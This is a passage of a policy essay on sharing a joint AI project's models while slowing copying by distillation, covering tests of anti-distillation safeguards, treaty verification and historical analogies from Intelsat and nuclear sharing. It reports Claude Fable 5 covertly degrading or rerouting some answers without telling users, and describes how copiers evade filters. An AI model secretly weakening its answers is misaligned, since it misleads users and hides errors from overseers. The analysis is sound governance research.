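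Improved training after the base model is finished could also have several sources. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from further training. Z.ai announced them only two months apart. Fine-tuning on a rival's answers and reinforcement learning on Z.ai's own tasks would both fit this pattern.

The leading companies also catch up with each other quickly. GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year. Epoch AI found that the longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. These companies have their own researchers and large amounts of compute, so a short lag by itself is poor evidence of copying.

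Amazon's Ergo is 84 days further behind the leading models than Kimi K3.1 Pro. An American company would be easier to sue for breaking a competitor's terms of service, which could explain part of the gap. But the two companies differ in many other ways, including how much they have invested in language models, so comparing this one pair of models doesn't show much about the effect.

All these measurements also start and end with public releases. The leaders use their models internally before they sell them, and sometimes do not sell them at all. Epoch AI's list of frontier models leaves out Mythos Preview, for example, and it warns that such omissions probably make the true gap larger than the measured one. Followers delay releases too. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 to customers before it published the weights, and Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3. A rival state would benefit from a model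 as soon as it was finished, so a lag that ends with the release of the weights can overstate how far ahead the leader is.

A treaty would probably make the followers' lag longer than any measured so far, because it would change several of these causes. If the project brought the leading companies together, they would stop publishing methods that outsiders could use, and outsiders could no longer choose among competing models to use as teachers. A ban on frontier training outside the project would also prevent another country from repeating, at a larger scale, what Meta did with Llama 3.1.

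How much the ban would lengthen the lag depends on its training compute threshold. The threshold in Forethought's draft is about 170 times the estimated training compute of Kimi K2.5, so today's open-weight developers could continue much as before.

A stricter ban would make access to the project's models matter more. Suppose access to today's leading models shortens their developers' lead from eight months to six. Under a ban that removed most other ways of catching up, outsiders might trail the project by 24 months without access, and by 12 if they could train on its models' answers. The project would have a longer lead than today's companies in both cases, but its promise of access would shorten that lead by a year.

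## Tests of safeguards that let people use a model without copying it

A joint project could try to keep its promise of access while making its models harder to copy. AI companies already use several safeguards for this, and researchers have tested some of them, nearly always on small models. In these tests, changing individual answers protected the models very little unless it also made the answers much less useful. Controls on who may ask, what they may ask about and how old the model is look more promising, but there is less evidence for them.

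### Hiding the reasoning

The simplest safeguard is to return a model's answer without its reasoning trace. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) compared this with other ways of protecting answers. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 10,000 questions in mathematics, programming and general conversation. Jiang changed the answers in nine ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on each version. Jiang also graded the changed answers to see what honest users would get. The table compares four of the changes with leaving the answers unchanged.

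| Change to the teacher's answers | Student, mathematics | Student, coding | Teacher, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Heavy rewording | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72.2% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of questions | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60.0% |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68.2% |
| Final answer only | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

Removing the reasoning steps was the only safeguard that did much damage to the student model, and it did so only in mathematics. The coding test has 164 problems, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Jiang suggests that coding skill is hard to protect because a program already contains the reasoning behind it.

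The last row probably exaggerates the harm to honest users. Deleting the working after a model has finished shouldn't change its final answer, so the teacher's fall to 12.6% suggests that the deletion often removed the answer too, or left it in a form the grading program couldn't read. If so, the student trained on damaged data, and the test also exaggerates the protection against copying.

Commercial developers take a milder approach: they return the full answer with a summary of the hidden reasoning. But *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) points out that summaries can introduce errors and leave out key steps. An engineer may therefore be unable to check how a model reached its result.

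Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, also found that summarising loses most of its protective effect once the copier trains the student further. They tested only mathematics, with students of at most 3 billion parameters. But serious developers do train their models further, so earlier tests that stopped after the first stage overstated the protection. Withholding more of the answer would protect more, but a mathematician who asks for a proof needs all of its steps.

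### Altering answers so that they teach less

A developer can also change how a model samples tokens so that its output is bad training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this using a small proxy model to stand in for the unknown student. The method makes a copy of the proxy that is slightly worse at a chosen task, such as solving maths problems. The teacher's sampling then favours tokens to which the worse copy assigns a higher probability than the original proxy does.

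This works because of a symmetry in the mathematics. Training the proxy on a token changes its weights in the direction that makes the token more likely. For very small changes, the harm this does to the proxy's ability is proportional to how much more likely the token becomes when the weights move in the direction that harms the ability. It is therefore enough to compare the two copies, which is much cheaper than trying out every possible token in training. The teacher picks each token a with a probability proportional to

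exp(log pₜ(a)/τ + λ · Δ(a)), where Δ(a) = (log q′(a) − log q(a)) / ε

Here pₜ(a) is the teacher's normal probability for the token, τ is the temperature, and λ sets the strength of the protection. The original proxy assigns the token a probability of q(a), the worse copy assigns it q′(a), and ε is the size of the change between those two models. Suppose the teacher is choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% at τ = 1. If λΔ is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, the probabilities become about 48% and 52%, so the teacher is now slightly more likely to choose the second token, which teaches less.

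In the main experiment, students trained on the teacher's answers did worse than they had before any training, while the teacher still solved about 70% of the problems. Savani and colleagues got the same effect on students by making the teacher's answers more random, but then the teacher solved only about 20%. The student and the proxy came from different model families, so the developer doesn't need to know which model the copier is training.

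This gives honest users more wrong answers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the student loses about 40% of its accuracy while the teacher loses 20%. Hartman and colleagues add that the text can become ungrammatical, with nonsensical words and repeated phrases.

The protection also depends on what the tester assumes about the copier. When Libon and colleagues varied the number of queries and one feature of the API, the student's loss ranged from about 40% to a few per cent. Honest users have to ask again when they get a wrong answer, so a project can't protect the method with a very low limit on queries. Javaheri and colleagues found that this safeguard, like summaries, loses most of its effect after further training unless it is so strong that it ruins the teacher. They think a company wouldn't accept even a 10%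 loss of accuracy. A joint project without competitors could perhaps impose a larger loss, but its partners would then be paying for deliberately worse answers.

Newer methods try to do less damage. Hartman and colleagues leave the final answer unchanged and delete a few influential sentences from the reasoning, which they identify by measuring which earlier sentences the model attends to most as it continues. Many of these sentences contain plans, doubts or checks of earlier work. In tests with two teacher models and four small student models, deletion consistently made the students worse at reasoning. It also makes the reasoning less useful to people who read it to judge how far to trust an answer, since the deleted checks and doubts are often what they would look for.

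Another approach described by Hartman and colleagues links the random choices used in answering similar questions from different accounts. Each user sees a normal answer, but someone who collects answers through many accounts gets less variety than expected. This would harm honest users less than adding mistakes to everyone's answers.

### Marking answers so that copying can be proved later

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that readers don't notice. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves, and the model slightly favours one half. Anyone with the key can then count the favoured tokens. An ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 of them, give or take seven. The odds of it containing 130 or more by chance are about one in 90,000.

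A student model that trains on watermarked answers may pick up the pattern faintly. If it chose favoured tokens 51% of the time instead of 50%, an inspector would need about 44,000 tokens of its output to reach the same level of confidence. That much text would cost less than a dollar at early 2025 prices. These figures are for the ideal case, in which each token is independent and the inspector knows that a model that had not trained on watermarked answers would choose favoured tokens exactly 50% of the time.

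Watermarks make little difference to honest users. Jiang suggests that they could avoid the trade-off between protection and quality, though *DistillGuard* did not test them. Javaheri and colleagues are less hopeful and describe methods based on subtle patterns in text as brittle. At best, a watermark provides evidence for punishing copying after it has happened.

A faint watermark in another developer's model could also be ambiguous evidence of deliberate copying. People with legitimate access will publish the project's answers on the web, where other developers will collect them, so the watermark could come from ordinary web data. A country accused by a US-led project might also reasonably refuse to accept a test that only the project can perform, so an independent body would need a copy of the key.

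### Checking identities and limiting volume

Copying is easier to recognise in many requests than in one. Anthropic describes a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any company might send this, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is building a training set. CNAS sorts the clues into four groups: what the customer asks for, who the customer appears to be, where the requests come from, and how they change over time.

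Javaheri and colleagues think companies should develop this approach further, but judge from public reports that it has found campaigns only in hindsight. As an exception, Google reports recognising one in real time. A joint project would need to know how many copiers such a system catches and how many honest customers it accuses, but I know of no controlled test that measures this.

Limits on volume work only if the project can count people as well as accounts. Suppose it allows each verified person a million tokens of answers a day. One person would need more than 17 years to collect 6.4 billion tokens, the larger estimate of the size of R1's fine-tuning set, but 1,000 people could do it in a week. A limit for a whole country would not help much, because a developer's use would be hard to notice in the total. If 50 million people each used 1,000 tokens a day, enough for a few short answers,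 the country would receive 50 billion tokens daily, nearly eight times as much as R1's set.

Identity checks and monitoring also reduce users' privacy. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, everyone who used Claude Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, so some independent testers withheld confidential test questions. Foreign governments would probably be even more reluctant to let a US-led project keep records of what their ministries and companies ask. The project could offer to store the records in the customer's country under joint supervision, but comparing requests from different countries would then be harder.

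### Narrow models and finished products

A project can also limit what outsiders may ask about. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. According to its *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 is for the public and passes most advanced requests about cyber attacks and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to a few vetted partners, beginning with organisations that defend important software.

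There is some evidence that this protects a skill from copying. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation involving a model of this class. Javaheri and colleagues add that a rival developer wanted to use Fable 5 to improve its own model's cyber skills, and that the safeguards reportedly stopped it. This is a single case, and the account comes from the company that built the safeguard, but it involves a frontier model and a real copier, unlike the laboratory tests.

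A model for one task, such as translation or reading medical scans, would reveal little about anything else. It might be easy to copy within its own field, since even the weak student models of 2023 could imitate a narrow skill. But a project may not mind if outsiders copy its translation skills, as long as they can't use them to catch up in AI research or cyber attacks. Outsiders would, however, get much less than general access, and a government that wanted help with thousands of unforeseen tasks would not consider a dozen narrow models an equal substitute.

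Finished products reveal even less, but software is a partial exception. In Jiang's test, none of the nine changes did much to stop the student from learning to code, so programs that a model writes may be good training material even without an explanation. However, the student never scored below 89%, so the test may have been too easy to show a difference. A project could sell the use of a program without sharing its code, but that would rule out the coding assistants that companies already pay for.

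### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it included a safeguard that worked without telling the user. This safeguard applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train a model across many computers. When a request seemed to involve distillation, Opus 4.8 answered it instead and the user saw a notice, as with requests about cyber attacks and biology.

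Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic said that Fable 5 would still handle these requests, but that it would limit the model's effectiveness by methods such as changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. The card contradicts some news reports, including Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, which said the requests were quietly sent to a weaker model. Silicon Canals reported that Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

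Fortune (2026) reported that researchers, developers and policy experts began objecting within hours. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the LessWrong forum, sets out the main objections. Users who don't know that a filter has wrongly caught them can't report the mistake, so the company has less information and less incentive to correct it. People working on AI safety could not tell whether their research counted as frontier development, and some hesitated to use the model at all. The post also argues that withholding help with AI research makes it harder for others to catch up and so concentrates power in a few companies.

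The post also gives a reason for secrecy. People trying to get past a filter can tell from a visible refusal whether they have succeeded, while a slightly worse answer leaves them guessing. One commenter doubted that worse answers would fool a well-funded developer for long and thought ordinary users would suffer most. Nobody has published a test that settles the question, because the safeguard was in use for only two days.

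On 11 June, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. In its apps, Opus now answers the affected requests and the user sees which model replied. In the API, these requests fail by default and the developer gets a reason. Another commenter on the LessWrong post reported that the visible version produced many more false positives, which Anthropic hoped to reduce. Visible safeguards also make outside testing harder. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their questions or passed them to Opus.

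### What a treaty partner could check

Forethought's draft treaty doesn't promise non-members the same service as members. A country that gave up frontier training would probably ask for such a promise, but hidden downgrading would make it almost worthless, because the country could not tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. Any disappointing result in a sensitive field might look like sabotage, even if the project had done nothing. Subtly altering answers to suspected copiers, as the three American agencies advise, would create the same problem.

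The country could test for a general downgrade by sending the same questions from its own accounts and from accounts in a member country. If the full model gets 80% right and the weakened one 75%, about 1,100 questions to each would reveal the difference four times out of five. But this test would miss a safeguard that affects 0.03% of traffic, because 1,100 ordinary requests would include, on average, only 0.33 affected ones. To find it, the country would have to guess which subjects the project was restricting and test those separately.

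The project could more easily keep a promise to tell all its partners when a reply is restricted than a promise to serve them all equally. The treaty could list the restricted subjects and require every reply to state which model produced it and whether a safeguard had intervened. Fable 5's revised API already does something similar when it refuses a request. Inspectors from several countries would still have to examine the project's systems from time to time, because a project that secretly weakened its answers could also send false notices. The project would lose whatever security it gained from secrecy, but its partners would have reason to believe it was keeping its promise.

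### Followers under the treaty's compute limit

In addition to the safeguards on the model, the treaty sets conditions for countries that use it, including a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. That limit is about 170 times the estimated compute for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used even less, 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to train DeepSeek-V3.2. A country could therefore host both developers and remain in good standing.

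Forethought requires that countries have "not themselves tried to train" such a model, but it isn't clear whether this covers a private company that trains one without its government's help. The compute condition would have little effect in countries where companies do most of the training unless it covered them too.

The project could lower the limit. Both models would still be legal at 10²⁵ FLOP, so the limit would have to drop to about 10²⁴ to cover them. Even that would not cover the copying itself. Fine-tuning a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token on 200 billion tokens of copied answers takes only about 4 × 10²² FLOP, and a follower could start from an open-weight model published before the treaty. A low limit would mainly restrict the base models followers could train, and that restriction would matter more as the project's own models improved.

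A lower limit is also much harder to verify. An Nvidia H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in a typical training run. At that rate, 10²⁷ FLOP would take 100,000 chips more than nine months. Other countries would have a good chance of noticing a data centre of that size from its construction and electricity use. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 1,000 chips about a month, and many ordinary data centres could do it, so inspectors would need records of who owns the chips and what they are running, including chips bought before the treaty. A lower limit would also affect many more universities and companies that don't intend to compete with the project.

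An explicit ban on distillation would address copying directly, but it would need a narrow definition because companies also distil models for harmless purposes, such as making a small customer-service model that is cheap to run. The treaty could allow distillation for models below a certain size or with the project's permission, and ban using answers from the project's models to train general-purpose models for others.

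Inspectors could look for violations in the project's records, which would show who had collected unusually large numbers of answers. A suspected model might also carry a watermark. The best evidence would be the training data used by that model's developer, but few companies would willingly show it to a foreign competitor, and copied answers can be hard to distinguish from text that the developer's own models wrote. None of these would be conclusive alone, but together they could justify a closer investigation.

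The penalty matters as much as the evidence. Under the draft, a country that loses its good standing loses all trade in AI with the members. Few governments would impose that on a whole country because one company had fine-tuned a model, so the threat might not deter anyone. A better rule would require a government to investigate when the project presents evidence against a local company, and to stop the company if the evidence holds up. It would be much easier for the project to verify that the government had acted than to find every instance of distillation. The project could suspend a country's access to the newest model after a first failure to act, and cut off AI trade only after repeated failures.

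### How long to delay a release

A release delay needs no inspection in other countries, and it still works if every other safeguard fails. As a simple illustration, not a published estimate, suppose outsiders get each model D months after the project starts using it, and followers need another L months to copy it. The followers then trail the project's internal frontier by about D + L months. A six-month delay and a four-month copying time would put them about ten months behind.

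This assumes that outsiders could not have got there sooner by themselves. If they would trail by N months with no access to the project's models, their actual lag is the smaller of D + L and N. Extending the delay beyond N − L months gives the project no further protection, because outsiders would reach the same level without its help.

The delay also makes the offer less attractive. A country will value access only if the project's model is better than what it can get elsewhere, including copies that other countries have made. The table assumes that copying takes four months. In the first case, developers outside the project keep training and would trail the project by eight months without access. In the second, most countries have stopped training and the remaining developers would trail by 24 months. The "advantage" is how many months the newly opened model is ahead of the best alternative.

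| Release delay | Lag if outsiders keep training | Advantage | Lag if most stop | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 4 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 8 months | 2 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | 8 months | None | 16 months | 4 months |

If outsiders keep training their own models, they will only want access to a recent one. Waiting four months to share each model gives the project all the protection it can get, and waiting a year leaves it offering a worse model than its competitors do. If most countries stop training, a year-old model is still the best available, and the project can keep a 16-month lead while it shares access.

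Copying limits the advantage even then. In the second case, a year-old model would be 12 months ahead of the alternatives if nobody could copy it, but copying cuts this to four months because a country that rejects the treaty can wait and use someone else's copy. Copying therefore reduces both the project's lead and the incentive to accept its conditions, and the other safeguards help with both if they slow copying.

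The four-month copying time would vary in practice. Followers continue their own research during the delay and can prepare a base model in advance, so they may need only weeks to copy the model once access opens. Each additional month of delay would then add less than a month to the project's lead. A strict compute limit, however, would leave followers with weaker base models and so slow their copying.

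The best delay would probably change over time. When the treaty begins, outsiders can still use free models that are only months behind, so the project would have to offer something recent to persuade them to stop training. As the free models become outdated, the project could gradually lengthen the delay without making its offer worthless. Countries would want to know this before they agreed. A government that stopped training in return for access after a three-month delay would feel cheated if the project later extended the delay to two years. By then, the country's own developers might have lost their staff and fallen too far behind to start again. The treaty could prevent such an extension by setting a maximum delay, which the draft lacks.

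Any delay hurts honest users. At the recent pace of progress, a six-month-old model is nearly as far behind the frontier as GPT-5 was behind GPT-5.5. That gap could be serious for people who protect hospitals or power grids against attackers with newer models. The project could give vetted defenders in partner countries early access, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. A few hundred known organisations are much easier to monitor than the general public, though each is another place from which answers could leak.

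## The historical record of sharing satellites and nuclear technology

Governments faced a similar choice with communications satellites and nuclear energy. In both cases, a few leading countries offered others the benefits of a strategic technology, hoping those countries would not develop rival versions. The main questions in each case are whether the shared benefits kept other countries from building their own versions, and whether the sharing helped them build.

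### Intelsat

Intelsat, the model for the "Intelsat for AGI" plan, began in 1964, when the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan, and Australia agreed to jointly own a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the terms. Members invested capital and paid to use the system. In exchange, they got satellite service, a return on their capital, the right to own their ground stations, and free access to all of Intelsat's inventions and technical data. Each country's companies could win contracts in proportion to its investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive.

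Intelsat's terms were much more generous than API access, which gives customers a model's answers but not its training methods. But members learned less than the terms suggest. By 1972, countries other than the United States had supplied 48% of Intelsat's capital, but American companies received 92% of its spending. European engineers could read about the satellites but got little practice building them. Nobody seems to have measured how much the technical data helped the countries that later built their own satellites.

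Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. The Soviet Union, which was not a member, launched a rival system called Intersputnik in 1971, but it stayed small. Domestic systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s.

Intelsat's long monopoly may not be due mainly to the benefits it shared, because Europe had little choice at first. According to Forethought, European governments considered threatening to set up a rival but realised that they lacked the technology. They accepted an American majority of the votes in return for a promise to renegotiate later, when they expected to be stronger. The first agreements also ruled out regional systems. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and let members set up separate systems if these were technically compatible with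 Intelsat and did it no significant economic harm. European countries had wanted their own satellites well before 1973, even though they already had Intelsat's service.

Intelsat's promise to serve all countries outlasted its monopoly. When it became a private company in 2001, member governments kept a separate body, now called ITSO, to make sure it continued to do so without discrimination. ITSO still has 149 member states, and its oversight now covers the satellite company SES, which bought Intelsat in July 2025. A country that gave up frontier training might want a similar guarantee, enforced by a body outside the project's control.

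### How conditions on launches encouraged Ariane

In the 1960s, the United States was the only country that could offer its allies a reliable launch for a communications satellite. A presidential directive of September 1965 barred American agencies from giving help that would significantly encourage foreign communications satellite systems. Any country that received help with satellites or rockets had to promise in writing to use it in line with Intelsat's rules.

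France and West Germany were by then planning communications satellites of their own, and they later merged their projects into Symphonie. In 1968 they asked NASA to launch two satellites. NASA agreed, for a fee, provided both sides regarded the project as experimental and any later use followed Intelsat's rules. Symphonie's directors took this to mean that the United States would not launch the satellites if they became a working commercial service, so they backed a European rocket, although it seemed more expensive and less certain to work.

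The United States then toughened its terms during negotiations. In October 1970, the State Department promised to launch a European satellite unless Intelsat made a finding against it, which the Europeans understood to require a two-thirds vote. In February 1971, it instead required a two-thirds vote in favour. Intelsat had 77 members, so if all of them voted, the number of votes needed to block a European satellite fell from 52 to 26. Comsat, the American company that managed Intelsat, and the American aerospace industry had lobbied for the tougher terms. In 1972, the United States also declined to support the coverage area that Europe wanted, which included North Africa and much of the Middle East.

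European governments approved the Ariane rocket in July 1973, too late for it to launch France and West Germany's Symphonie satellites. Europe's previous rocket had failed, so the two countries accepted an American launch and confirmed that the satellites were experimental. But Ariane first flew in 1979, and by 1986 the Los Angeles Times, in *Europe Satellite-Orbiter Falters and Is Destroyed*, described it as the main competitor to the American space shuttle. The failed flight in that report was carrying an Intelsat satellite. According to Arianespace's press kit for a 2007 launch, Ariane had launched more than 60% of the Intelsat satellites then in service.

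The American conditions were only one cause. European governments had begun work on a joint rocket before the 1965 directive, and France also wanted missiles for its nuclear weapons. A CIA report, *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program*, describes the desire to improve Europe's long-term position in aerospace as a primary motive for the satellites. In late 1971, the council of Europe's space research organisation agreed to prefer European rockets even if they cost up to 25% more than foreign ones. Governments willing to pay that much more for independence will probably not give it up just because they are offered a good service.

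Even so, reliable access might have changed the decision. Britain thought a European rocket was a waste of money and preferred to buy American launches. In September 1970, European negotiators told the United States that they could not afford both their own rockets and a large share in NASA's next programme, which included the space shuttle. They would consider joining the American programme if they could buy launches without political conditions. The share under discussion was about $1 billion over ten years, roughly what they expected to spend on their own rocket. The United States had a chance to guarantee launches in return for Europe giving up its own rocket, but it lost much of its credibility by changing the terms four months later.

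Forethought's draft treaty would give a joint project similar freedom to change the terms, since the project decides which models to open and when. Symphonie suggests that countries with an AI industry would look closely at that clause. Even with access to the project's models, they might still want AI companies of their own, just as Europeans could already make calls through Intelsat but wanted companies that could build and sell satellites.

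### Atoms for Peace and India's bomb

President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace in 1953. Under this programme and similar ones, the United States and its allies supplied other countries with research reactors, nuclear materials and training, in return for promises to use them peacefully. The programme was meant to share the benefits of nuclear energy without spreading nuclear weapons.

Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS. *Exporting Disaster*, a critical history of Canadian reactor sales, puts the reactor's cost at about $17 million, of which Canada paid $9.5 million as foreign aid. The United States supplied the heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. All uranium reactors turn some of their fuel into plutonium, which can be used in bombs, and reactors of this type do so very efficiently. According to *Exporting Disaster*,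 the Canadian reactor on which CIRUS was modelled had made plutonium for the American weapons programme.

India needed a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium chemically from used fuel. It opened one at Trombay in 1964, according to RallyPoint, and used it to extract the plutonium for its first nuclear test on 18 May 1974. Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) called India the only country to have exploded a bomb made from materials imported for peaceful purposes.

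India had promised to use the heavy water only for research into atomic energy and its use for peaceful purposes. It maintained that it had kept this promise because the test was a "peaceful nuclear explosion". According to a State Department cable, Schneider's *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, the United States had told India in 1970 that it would not accept this interpretation. But by then India had the reactor, the heavy water and the plant. Burr reports in *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* that the test still surprised the United States, partly because its intelligence agencies had not been looking for signs of one. Policymakers in the Nixon administration had given the Indian programme a fairly low priority.

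In India, sharing therefore failed to prevent a weapons programme and supplied much of what the programme needed. The vague promise made this easier. Forethought's draft treaty has a similar gap, because it doesn't settle whether customers may train their own models on answers from the project's models. The project would do better to define this before it opens access than to send a warning 14 years later, as happened with India.

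### Does civilian nuclear help lead to weapons?

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced threats to their security. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann also examined the Indian and Pakistani programmes and concluded that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

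The study prompted a published exchange with four critics (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, *Correspondence*, 2010) and later a detailed challenge over causation and selection. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian help, so the agreements could result from its ambitions. The stronger pattern in threatened countries fits both explanations, because a threat might lead a government to misuse technology it already has or to ask for the technology in the first place.

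Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, compared how often countries with and without a power reactor in operation or under construction started weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000. This measure is narrower than Fuhrmann's, whose data included more than 20 countries that had signed agreements about nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Each of Miller's observations is one country in one year. The numbers of new programmes below are calculated from Miller's percentages.

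| Country had | Observations | New weapons programmes | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| Neither | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| A power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |

The first two rows seem to support Fuhrmann, and the last two point slightly the other way. Countries that build reactors are also richer and more industrialised, which makes a weapons programme easier even without reactors. When Miller adjusted the first comparison for this, countries with a nuclear energy programme had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of Miller's nine statistical models, energy programmes were associated with fewer weapons programmes, though none of the effects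 was clearly different from zero.

With only 15 new weapons programmes in the data, a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed. Miller also deliberately left out research reactors, and India's plutonium came from one. Broad technical help may therefore make weapons more likely even if commercial power stations do not, so the two studies can both be right. Miller notes that Kroenig's research links proliferation to a more specific kind of help, the transfer of bomb designs or of technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel.

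Miller gives two reasons why nuclear energy programmes might restrain countries from building nuclear weapons, and both bear on model access. The first is that energy programmes attract attention from inspectors, foreign suppliers and intelligence agencies, whereas Israel, North Korea and Iraq made much of their progress at secret sites. Similarly, a joint project can see what its API customers ask for, but it learns much less about a country it refuses to serve.

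The second reason is that countries depended on their suppliers. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A country that angered its suppliers could lose its fuel as well as its trade. In the 1970s, the United States wholly or partly stopped exports of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or got stricter safeguards on them. A joint project would have even more leverage if it were the only supplier of the best models. But it would lose that leverage over any country that had copied a model good enough for its needs, which would make losing access a weaker penalty for copying.

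### Fuel or the means to make it

A country can run nuclear power stations without making its own fuel. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3–5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. Since the same centrifuges can produce both, a country that can make its own reactor fuel is close to being able to make a bomb. Sokolski warns that governments can hide enrichment plants, and that even at a declared plant, inspectors might not notice the production of weapons material in time.

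Suppliers have therefore tried to offer fuel without the technology to make it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, owns a fuel bank in Kazakhstan with about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. A country whose supply fails for political reasons can buy from the bank if it has accepted inspections, and it doesn't have to give up the right to enrich uranium. The bank removes only one argument for enriching, the fear that foreign suppliers will cut the country off.

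The United States has sometimes also asked countries to give up making nuclear fuel in return for civilian nuclear cooperation. The United Arab Emirates and Taiwan both agreed to this, as Cleary describes in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, so some governments will accept a product and give up the means to make it. But both countries depend heavily on American protection, and one with stronger ambitions or a large AI industry might refuse.

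API access resembles the fuel in that the customer gets something useful while the supplier keeps the means of production. But unlike fuel, a model's answers can help make another model. The table compares the two with other goods that leading countries have supplied or withheld.

| Good | What is left after use | What a rival needs to exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite service | Nothing | Can't be used to build a satellite |
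| Reactor fuel | Used fuel containing plutonium | A reprocessing plant |
| Enrichment technology | The machines and the know-how | Uranium and time |
| API access | The saved answers | Chips, a base model and further training |

Saved answers are therefore more like the used fuel from India's CIRUS reactor. Ordinary operation of the reactor produced plutonium, which India could extract at Trombay, much as ordinary use of a model produces answers that someone with chips can use to fine-tune another model. Withholding frontier chips, as Forethought proposes, is weaker protection than withholding a reprocessing plant, because fine-tuning needs few chips and many developers already have base models. A supplier can also require the return of used fuel, as Russia does for the power reactor it built in Iran, but it can't take back saved answers.

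Enrichment technology leaked by another route, through an insider. In the early 1970s, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a joint enrichment company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. He took centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers back to Pakistan, where they became the basis of its enrichment programme, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Urenco had not offered Pakistan any of this as a shared benefit, so even a very strict limit on outside access would not have stopped him. A joint project with nine founding countries would have many more staff and contractors to watch, and a single copy of its weights would be worth far more to a rival than years of API access.

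### How far the comparisons reach

There was only one Intelsat, and we cannot know what Europe would have done if American launches had come without conditions. There are more nuclear cases, but still few. Miller counts 17 countries that pursued nuclear weapons after 1954. Four of the nine that had energy programmes at the end of their pursuit got the bomb (about 44%), compared with three of the eight without such programmes (about 38%). Reclassifying a single country can change these results noticeably. If North Korea moves from the second group to the first, the success rates become 50% and about 29%.

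Followers also took much longer in these cases than in AI, where open-weight developers typically trail the leaders by about six months. India tested its bomb 18 years after the CIRUS agreement. Symphonie reached orbit more than nine years after Intelsat's first satellite, and Ariane first flew six years after European governments approved it. Suppliers had time to notice problems and change the rules, but they still often acted late. Intelsat's members took four years, from 1969 to 1973, to renegotiate their agreement and bring the new one into force. If a joint AI project's members took that long to tighten the terms of access, followers could copy several generations of its models in the meantime.

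Nuclear and space goods were also easier to track than a model's answers. Reactors and rockets are large, and inspectors can weigh uranium and heavy water to see whether any is missing. Even so, according to Schneider's cable, Canada's nuclear regulator thought in 1972 that enough material for a first bomb could easily be diverted and passed off as scrap or processing losses. Still, an inspector has some chance of noticing that ten kilograms of plutonium are missing from a country's declared stock, whereas a developer can copy ten billion tokens of a model's answers without removing anything.

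## Estimates of what a lead of several months is worth

Suppliers of nuclear technology had years to notice a follower and respond. A joint AI project might have about six months, which is how far open-weight models usually trail the leaders today. It might have somewhat longer if a treaty slowed the followers. Whether that is enough depends on how much AI improves in the meantime and what the project needs the time for.

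### Turning months into capability

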